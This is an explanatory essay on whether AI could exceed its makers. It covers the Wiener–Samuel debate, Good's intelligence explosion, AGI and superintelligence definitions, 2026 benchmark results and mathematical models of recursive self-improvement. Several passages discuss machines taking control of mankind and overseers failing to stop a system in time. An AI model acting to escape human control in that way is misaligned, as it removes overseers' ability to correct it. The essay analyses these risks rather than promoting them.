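# Machines smarter than their makers and what to do about them

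## What it means for a machine to exceed its makers

Researchers use the term "superintelligence" for an AI system that would outperform large groups of human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but several companies are trying. Their efforts have revived questions nearly as old as the electronic computer about whether such machines would design better ones, whether people could keep control of them, and how much power they would give their owners. These questions all assume that a machine can outdo the people who made it, which one had already done in a small domain by 1960.

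### The checkers program

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, wrote a checkers program that improved with practice until it played better than he did. A photograph in Burck's *Fortune* feature *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) shows him in 1959 at a checkers board, working the control panel of an IBM 7090.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, explained how such machines learn, without naming Samuel. The simplest kind of game-playing machine scores each legal move on quantities such as pieces won or lost and the mobility of the pieces. It gives each quantity a fixed weight and plays the move with the highest total. An opponent soon learns its habits and how to beat it. A learning machine periodically reviews its past games, calculates which weights would have matched the won games better than the lost ones, and plays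 on with those weights. After ten to twenty hours of this, Wiener wrote, the checkers machines were clearly better than the person who had programmed them. They remained clumsy in the end game because they used one strategy throughout, and a nearly empty board calls for a different one.

Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He used checkers to argue, against common belief, that a machine can produce something nobody put into it and that its maker cannot always step in and change its course. He thought people may be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has finished the job, when criticism is no use. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. An operator may likewise have a working off switch and not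 know that it is time to use it. In Wiener's industrial example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also warned that a machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival, if the rules for scoring the games differed from what the country wanted.

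Samuel replied in *Science* that September, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He defended the claim Wiener had rejected, that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in." He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) still thought the fears "largely unjustified" and attributed them to an "almost paranoid obsession", although he also expected computers to invade many of the fields that Wiener had once thought closed to them.

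Samuel was right about where the program's play came from. He wrote the rule it used to adjust its weights, and its moves can all be explained without supposing that the machine has a will. But he did not choose the weights that beat him, and if he had known good ones in advance, the program would have had nothing to learn. Wiener saw that a programmer's instructions can have consequences the programmer did not foresee, and that a slow overseer may discover them too late. He went too far, though, in writing that the checkers machines had escaped the fully effective control of their maker. Samuel lost games, but he could have cut the power between any two moves, and nothing outside the board depended on the result. The danger Wiener described requires a machine that acts faster than its operator can follow, in a setting where people cannot simply start again, as they can in checkers.

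Samuel's side of the argument has also weakened for a reason neither man could have considered in 1960. Developers of present-day AI write a training procedure that uses data to adjust an enormous number of weights, and the system's behavior comes from those weights. People still start the process, but "rules specified by the programmer" now describes much less of what happens afterwards.

### Turing, Good and the last invention

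Wiener mentioned the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who had imagined machines taking control of mankind. Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of the theory of computation, had invoked Butler nine years earlier in a 1951 lecture titled *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. Turing suggested that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, but he did not explain how this would happen.

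The statistician I. J. Good worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War. The two played chess there and talked about intelligent machines. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, traces Good's later interest to 1960, when IBM asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise simple patterns. Good came to think that such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine.

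In a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a merely average artificial mind would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

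If the machine surpasses people at everything, as the definition says, it surpasses them at machine design, and that step is hard to fault. An "explosion" requires more, because each generation might find the next one harder to design, and only a model of growth can show how that difficulty balances against the machines' increasing ability. With the phrase "any man", Good also compared his machine with the cleverest individual, a natural choice for someone who had known Turing. But large organisations now build AI systems, and a machine could outclass each of their employees individually and still do less than all of them together. A machine that is ultraintelligent in Good's sense therefore does not automatically exceed its makers.

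Barrat points out that people who quote the paper usually leave out the condition Good attached to the last invention, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good did not assume that people would work this out for themselves. Barrat notes that the paper's opening sentence is usually left out too: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good was writing during the Cold War, and Barrat reads him as believing that only an intelligence better than ours could deal with the arms race and the other troubles of the time.

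Good later changed his mind. In 1998, when he was in his eighties, the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote it in the third person, and nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant. In it Good says he now suspects that "survival" should read "extinction", that international competition makes it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people are lemmings. This is weak evidence for anything except what Good thought late in life, and his only argument was the mention of competition, which the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had discussed at more length in 1993. In 1965 Good had thought the outcome depended on whether the machine would be docile, but by 1998 he was worried that people might build it whether it was docile or not.

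### Three ways to exceed a maker

A machine can be better than its makers at one thing. Samuel's program played checkers better than he did, and chess engines play better than the people who build them. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed its makers at the board game Go, and the company's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can. None of these systems can do anything outside its own field.

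*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as an AI system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. According to the report, the first AGI will already be far better than people at many of these tasks, because the abilities of current systems are uneven in the same way. An AGI need not exceed its makers overall, because they are far better than the median person at building AI.

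Superintelligence is the most demanding case. Genewein and colleagues compare it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about the size of a whole research specialty or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence reliably beats such a group on virtually any task and takes perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They limit the group to 2010 technology because people with modern tools could in principle meet any standard by first building a superintelligence and then asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which a system counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They did not adopt it, partly because people would still have to decide which outputs were worth having.

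Behind these informal marks is a formal measure that two of the report's authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposed in 2007. It scores an agent π by its average success over every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. No one can compute the score exactly, but Genewein and colleagues use it to argue that intelligence lies on a continuum, which lets them leave the boundaries of AGI and superintelligence rough. Because the score is an average, two systems with the same score can have entirely different strengths. Anyone who wants to know whether a machine could take over a particular job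 or escape a particular safeguard needs to know those strengths.

### What digital minds have, and what still binds them

Genewein and colleagues doubt that machines would stop anywhere near the human level, because a computer can do things with a program that biology cannot do with a brain.

The most obvious advantage machines have is speed. Current language models can take in several books in seconds, and more hardware makes their internal processing faster or lets more of it run in parallel. They also have larger memories than people, and have already memorised large parts of the internet. Unlike a human mind, a program can be copied together with everything it has learned, paused, restored from a backup or moved to a better computer. A company that has trained one good specialist can therefore have as many as it can afford to run. Copies can also learn from one another directly. If they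 share the same design, they can pool the numerical adjustments each has drawn from its own experience, whereas people have to compress what they know into speech and writing. This kind of learning has limits, since watching someone else act is sometimes not enough to learn how to decide.

Developers already use copying on a large scale. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI used 10,000 autonomous agents to show, in September 2026, that the equations governing fluid flow can break down, which resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. TechRadar's *It feels like working with another staff-level engineer* describes more than 1,000 agents producing a working prototype of an operating system in eight days. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload drops at least fourfold a year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000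 in six years. More advanced systems may each need more computing power, which would offset some of the saving. Adding copies also does not automatically produce a superintelligence, and Genewein and colleagues say that how large groups of agents achieve more than their members is poorly understood.

A superintelligence would also face limits that no amount of intelligence could remove. Information cannot travel faster than light, and erasing it takes energy. Some problems need more computation than any machine could perform, and others cannot be solved by any general method, as Gödel and Turing showed in the 1930s. Measurements are never perfectly precise, so predictions fail beyond some range. Perhaps the most practical limit is that physical processes take time. Where nobody can simulate an organism or an economy accurately enough, someone has to run the experiment and wait for the result,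 and building anything takes materials as well as time.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that this list of limits settles little about particular feats, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. The limits on computation mostly concern worst cases, and good approximate answers often need little computation. None of the limits is close to human ability, since people are subject to the same physics and have slower brains. The limits are a reason to doubt that a machine could remake the world overnight, but a much weaker reason to think its makers could keep up with it.

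### The systems of December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, had gone unproved since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day later, using several independent checking programs.

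Alpöge spent about six weeks on the proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He steered the search while Claude developed the arguments, and towards the end Claude was well ahead of him. He does not yet understand all of the arguments. This is very close to the situation Wiener described, in which people understand a task only after it is finished, except that here the delay does no harm. The case also partly supports Samuel. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean relies on a small core program that only applies the axioms of logic, and that programmers have written versions of this core in several languages, which are unlikely to share a bug. The core is the kind of machine Samuel described, one that does what its makers told it to do. Because such a machine has checked the proof, people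 can rely on it even if they cannot read it.

On this one problem, Claude and Alpöge together did what an entire research field had failed to do for 167 years, which is close to the standard for superintelligence on a single task. Results on office work are weaker. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been giving models jobs its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results as it would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models earned an average of 65% of the available marks in the October 2026 round. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a November round with six models, in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six met the standard for an employee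 on any task. They tended to settle for first attempts, had trouble picking out the main findings, and preferred their own output to better human work.

Fable 5.2 passed nothing, although its average looks high. An employer cannot publish a report that is only four-fifths sound, and someone has to find the fifth that falls short.

The Remote Labor Index measures something similar on a larger scale. It consists of 240 paid freelance projects, worth $144,000 in all, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best AI met that standard on 2.5% of projects at launch. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, met it on 16.1%. That is a very fast rise, but more than four-fifths of the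 projects still fell short. The failures can be hard to see. In one architecture project, an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a building, but the actual 3D model was flawed. When the evaluators tried replacing human judges with AI, the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold.

Whether these results amount to AGI depends on whom the machine is compared with. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's Greg Brockman declared that AGI was here. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) set the standard as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, and judged Fable 5.2 "almost" there. He had it recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless. Fable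 fixed each fault within minutes of his pointing it out, but noticed none of them unprompted. Mollick, Epoch AI and the Remote Labor Index all compare AI with experts or professionals. The case for AGI is much stronger if the comparison is with the median person, as in Genewein and colleagues' standard, since a typical person would also fail most of those freelance projects. No current system is a superintelligence by any reading of these results, because a superintelligence would have to beat whole professions at nearly everything.

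Machines tend to be stronger at tasks whose results can be checked automatically, and this was already true of Samuel's program. Checkers has a winner, so the program could correct its weights against its record of wins and losses without a person judging its play. Similarly, a proof in Lean either passes the checker or fails. In both cases a machine can make an enormous number of attempts and keep what works. There is no comparable test for whether a report buries its main finding or a course on poetry is dull, so models still need a person to judge such work. Designing AI systems, the activity on which Good's argument depends, involves both kinds of work. A researcher can often measure whether a change to the code makes training faster, but deciding which experiment deserves a month of computing time is much more like the work on which the models failed at Epoch AI.

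## Mathematical models of machines that design better machines

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than people can, and that each of its successors can do the same.

Both premises could be true of machines that improve very little. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 50% better, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before it. The machines then improve forever but never reach twice the original's ability. Or suppose every redesign adds the same amount but takes twice as long as the last. If the first takes a month, the eleventh takes 85 years. Good gave a reason to expect each machine to improve on its predecessor, but no reason to expect the improvements to stay large or come quickly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good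 on the grounds that ideas may become harder to find, or that some input the machines cannot supply may run short.

### Three kinds of growth

Researchers fill the gap with an equation for how fast ability grows. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, begins with a form common in recent models:

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here A is some measure of an AI system's ability, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. The constant k sets the general pace. The exponent r is the strength of the feedback, meaning how much existing ability helps to produce more.

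When r is exactly 1, a system with twice the ability improves twice as fast, so ability grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. When r is below 1, ability keeps rising but the yearly percentage gain falls. When r is above 1, the percentage gain keeps rising, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In the table, all three cases start from an ability of 1, with k set at 1 per year.

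| Time elapsed | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 6 months | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 11 months | 2.1 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 1 year | 2.25 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 10 years | 36 | 22,000 | – |

After three months, anyone with slightly noisy data would struggle to tell the cases apart, even though one of them reaches infinity nine months later. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to actually become infinite. An infinite value on some date means that something left out of the equation must have started to limit growth by then, and the practical question is how far ability climbs before that happens.

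### Two drags on research

Nothing so far explains why r should have one value and not another. For that, Ord and most other modellers turn to an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is now the stock of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in each other's way or finding the same things. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the researchers to double its rate of discovery. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones. It makes the power of A on the right less than 1, so the growth rate falls toward zero if the number of researchers stays fixed. On Jones's account, technology has kept advancing exponentially only because the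 population, and with it the supply of researchers, has grown.

AI changes this because software can do the work of researchers. If A is the efficiency of that software, then doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting that into Jones's equation raises the power of A from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when this power is above 1, which happens when λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.7, for instance, a β of 0.5 gives a power of 1.2 and growth accelerates, while a β of 0.9 gives 0.8 and growth fades. Both drags are present in both cases, but growth can accelerate despite them because discoveries now produce more researchers. Discoveries about wheat or transistors did this only slowly, by feeding a larger population.

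Ord points out that this models growth in labour, not intelligence, because the chips run more and more researchers of the same quality. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Solomonoff's doublings and the time per generation

Ray Solomonoff modelled machines as additions to the research workforce in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), ten years before Jones wrote. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the halving time would fall to two years, and that it would keep shrinking as the artificial workforce grew. His equations reach infinity in a finite time at any positive level of spending. This takes about 4.6 years if a year's spending is enough to match the whole human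 community at starting prices, about 11 years at a tenth of that spending, and about 21.5 years at a hundredth. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from falling prices rather than from spending.

Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, so he claimed only that the artificial community would become at least 100 times as large as the human one in those 11 years.

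Ord gives a simpler version of the idea. Suppose AI does all the work of speeding up computers, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so the computers double in speed infinitely many times in four years.

The result changes if no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, 45 in all, and make computers 16 times as fast. After that each doubling takes three months, so growth is exponential again. At the end of the fourth year, when the original calculation gives infinity, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. Their speed is then rising sixteenfold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold when the process began.

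Ord's theorem generalises this. The generation time is his term for the time between an improvement in AI and the further improvement it helps produce. Ability reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if, it rises without limit over successive generations and the generation times add up to a finite total. The generation times must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough. Generations lasting 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to two years, but generations lasting 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on add up to an unlimited time, so they produce no singularity.

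Whether machines' ability becomes infinite in a finite time depends much more on how quickly generation times shrink than on the size of each improvement. If generation times shrink quickly enough, adding one unit of ability per generation is enough. If every generation takes six months, ability stays finite however large each improvement is. For example, a machine that squares its ability each generation goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in two years, which is far faster than exponential growth, but its ability is still finite on every date. Equations like dA/dt = k·A^r don't capture this distinction because their feedback is instantaneous. In these equations, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity, but Ord shows that this results from the form of the equations and isn't true of faster-than-exponential growth in general.

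He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software wrapped around a model in seconds, but better training methods take months, and a successor to the machines that print today's chips could take decades. The fast cycles improve only a small part of what makes AI research better, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower cycles also advance. He finds it plausible that growth starts out exponential at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI takes over the work and generation times fall, settles into a much faster exponential once they can fall no further, and finally levels off.

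*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Mikhail Burtsev, 2026) arrives at a similar limit using a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. It compares how much an improvement in AI adds to later research with how much harder that research has become. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect of a gain can at best double every six months, however many chips or researchers a developer adds. Burtsev also shows that an industry can be above 1 even when every company in it is below 1, because improvements spread between companies and come back. A test on one developer's internal records could therefore miss a feedback loop that runs through the industry.

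### The elasticity condition and its calibration

Measuring the loop requires more detail than a single exponent r. Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into links and describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. They use A for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method halves the compute needed to train a model to a given standard.

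Efficiency affects further discovery by two routes. Past discoveries directly make the next ones easier or harder to find. Greater efficiency also produces more capable AI systems, which then help with the research. An effect that passes through two links is the product of their elasticities, so the total is

(efficiency → discovery) + (capability → discovery) × (efficiency → capability)

Progress sustains its own acceleration when this total is above 1, with human labour and compute held fixed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct elasticity is 0.4, that capability rises by 0.5% when efficiency rises by 1%, and that discovery rises by 0.9% when capability rises by 1%. The total is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.85. Each time efficiency doubles, the rate of discovery rises only 1.8-fold, so yearly percentage growth falls by about a tenth. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the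 0.9 rises to 1.4, the total becomes 0.4 + 1.4 × 0.5 = 1.1, and each doubling of efficiency raises percentage growth by about 7%. Neither case requires AI to do all the research, and a laboratory that had automated everything could still have a total below 1.

To put numbers on their model, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI systems. Historically, tripling training efficiency has raised the score by about seven points. They also estimate that efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year, so a given percentage increase in research effort produces about the same percentage increase in efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, a seven-point gain would have to triple research effort in turn, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

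Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Over about the same period, the productivity increase engineers got from AI went from roughly nothing to fourfold, according to a survey of Anthropic's staff. That works out to about 9% a point. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold increase. They consider even fourfold very likely too high, because it rests on people's impressions of their own work, and conclude that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration over that period.

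That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising. If it began near zero and rose steadily, the latest points would be worth about twice the average and would already exceed the threshold, provided the fourfold figure is accurate. The threshold is also uncertain. The published estimates of efficiency growth they list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training and others the whole process. Using tenfold instead of threefold in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which would reverse their conclusion, while using 2.5-fold raises it to about 18%. A better estimate of how fast AI is becoming more efficient would help most in determining whether the loop is closing.

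### Compute, data and judgement as bottlenecks

A total elasticity above 1 today might not stay above 1, because each link in the loop depends on other inputs and weakens if one of them runs short.

The most disputed input is compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. A company that suddenly gained a million AI researchers would still have the same chips for testing their ideas. If nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one without a large test run, most of those researchers would be waiting for chips. If cleverer researchers can choose better experiments, or learn as much from smaller ones, they can make up for the shortage. Economists would call labour and compute complements in the first case and substitutes in the second.

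In a 2025 paper, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out whether research staff and compute can substitute for each other. They examined how the balance between the two changed as their relative price changed. Their estimates range from fixed proportions, in which more of one is useless without more of the other, to easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure what each team achieves. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

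Compute for training may be a bottleneck too. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI models with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run contributed a factor of about 2,700, and changes that help equally at any scale contributed only about 2.6. If this holds generally, even brilliant new methods could help little until someone has built the data centres needed to use them at scale. A good counterargument, which Cunningham and colleagues also make, is that developers looked for methods that exploit growing compute because their supply was growing rapidly. With a fixed supply they would have looked for different methods, and we can't tell from the historical record what they would have found.

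Software would also have to replace a lot of growth that now comes from chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which counts both chips and how well software uses them, grows about tenfold a year. Cheaper hardware contributes a factor of about 1.5, rising investment 2.5 and better algorithms 3. More than half of the growth, in proportional terms, therefore comes from buying more and better chips, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration leaves that part out. In practice, AI companies use their successes to pay for more chips. This wider economic loop adds to the feedback, but more slowly, because it requires building factories and power stations, and it ends if investment outgrows the economy that pays for it.

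Data may be less of an obstacle than it first appears. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering the text that models first learn from probably helps only once, but developers can keep producing material for the later stages of training, possibly with help from AI systems. This works best where a computer can check the answers. Ord suggests that performance may level off in fields without such checks, even with unlimited compute.

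The same unevenness affects research. Suppose half the cost of training a model lies in steps that AI can optimise, and the other half in steps that need a human insight. Even if AI made the first half free, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for progress that accelerates while AI works through the parts it is good at, then stalls at the rest. They also think AI progress might accelerate on narrow, checkable work such as optimising code without accelerating on most of the work people pay for. When Epoch AI gave models its own work, it found weaknesses of the kind that could cause a stall, such as settling for first attempts and missing the main findings.

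Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the role of human judgement in AI research. Tadepalli objects to treating research labour as a single quantity, because that implies enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a given quantity of compute yields on those tasks. In his model, self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little compute for its own tasks, but progress is still limited by how fast people do the rest. Improving only capability spreads a fixed stock of compute over more and more tasks, leaving less for each.

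Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return to research that must be above 1. For efficiency, the return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. His best estimate is 1.07, which is barely enough. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4 for a similar quantity, starting from the assumption that AI already does all the research. Other central estimates that Tadepalli collects run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. For capability, his estimate is 3.45. When he varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases, and the return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%.

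Tadepalli says that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, and there are good reasons to believe him. His capability estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. He combines the growth in the length of task that models can complete with the spread of lengths among 96 of METR's test tasks, and infers that each doubling of the manageable length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But METR chose those tasks for a test, and real research may contain many more long ones. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, so it cannot be used to settle the dispute that Whitfill and Wu left open. Its most useful result is probably that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs would together remove only 24%. Cunningham and colleagues' verdict also depends heavily on a rate of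 efficiency progress, but theirs concerns the compute needed to train a model, while Tadepalli's concerns the compute needed to run one.

The two calibrations are compatible, because the loop could be too weak now and strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's recent contribution to research has been strong enough to sustain an acceleration, while Tadepalli asks whether the loop would eventually become strong enough if the trends of the last few years continued.

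### What the letter A stands for

All these models require a number for ability, but there is no agreed way to assign one. For example, chess programs have improved at a roughly linear rate when measured by Elo rating. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, from which one can calculate the odds that one player beats another, and the same programs have improved exponentially on that measure. Ord argues that AI progress in general has the same ambiguity, so whether it is speeding up can depend on the choice of scale. His test for a singularity is less sensitive to that choice, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

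Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. METR's time horizon, the length of task a system completes half the time, would be infinite for a system that never failed at the kinds of task tested. That system might still learn slowly or lack creativity. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed, in which computing resources grow rapidly, from an explosion of intelligence, and considers whether intelligence might have an upper bound. A researcher who ran a thousand times faster would still reach the same dead ends, only sooner. Most of the models above describe efficiency or speed, so connecting them to intelligence takes a further argument.

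Better measurement would only partly remove the difficulty, because whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future course of the feedback, and strong feedback later can make up for weak feedback now. Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion unless one assumes the form of the equation. An elasticity above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but he would also look at whether the elasticity is rising and how much further generation times can fall.

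### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that supporters of the hypothesis have not justified their growth assumptions. The hypothesis holds that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad says that such an unusual claim starts out improbable and needs correspondingly strong evidence, though he does not call such growth physically impossible.

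He argues that fast growth often stops. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at about 11 billion.

Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies put in much more labour and money. Thorstad also doubts that better hardware brings a proportional gain in intelligence. *Summary against the singularity hypothesis*, a digest of his paper, reports that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and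 2022, but that exponential gains in hardware have brought only linear gains at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

The point about hardware is weaker than it looks, because what counts as "linear" depends on the scale, as it does with Elo ratings. The same objection applies to reports that AI ability is growing exponentially, so it leaves both sides with less evidence.

The objection that ideas get harder to find is a better one, but it is not decisive. Jones's equation already includes this difficulty, and growth can still accelerate once discoveries add to the research workforce, which new drugs and crops could not do. It remains to be shown that the larger workforce outweighs the increasing difficulty, so Thorstad's demand for evidence is reasonable here. David Chalmers, one of the philosophers he answers, relied on the idea that more intelligent systems are proportionately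 better at designing intelligent systems, which assumes most of what the models have to establish. The estimates Tadepalli collected fall on both sides of 1, which makes acceleration a serious possibility but is well short of the strong evidence Thorstad asks for.

How improbable the hypothesis is at the outset depends on which period of history one looks at. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth of population and technology sped up as the population grew, the same pattern as in the equation with r above 1. Accelerating growth is not so strange on that record, but the pattern broke down in the twentieth century, as in Thorstad's own example. Genewein and colleagues accept that sustained accelerating growth is a strong assumption and that friction usually bends such curves into an S shape. They add that nobody knows at what level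 of ability the curve would bend for AI.

Thorstad sets aside weaker claims about AI and economic growth, though he thinks they deserve serious consideration. Several of the dangers people associate with an explosion require only these weaker claims. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster and never accelerates it beyond that. The growth curve would have no singularity and would meet none of the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration, but developers would make a decade of progress every year.

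## Measurements of how much AI speeds up the building of AI

A tenfold speed-up is hypothetical, but developers already use AI to build AI, and several groups tried to measure the effect during 2026. People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean at least three things: that AI assists research, that this assistance makes models improve faster, and that AI can build its own successor without human help. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the next. A company could hand most of its programming to AI and improve its models no faster, if something other than programming was limiting its progress. It could also double its pace of improvement while people still made every important decision.

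### Eight times the code

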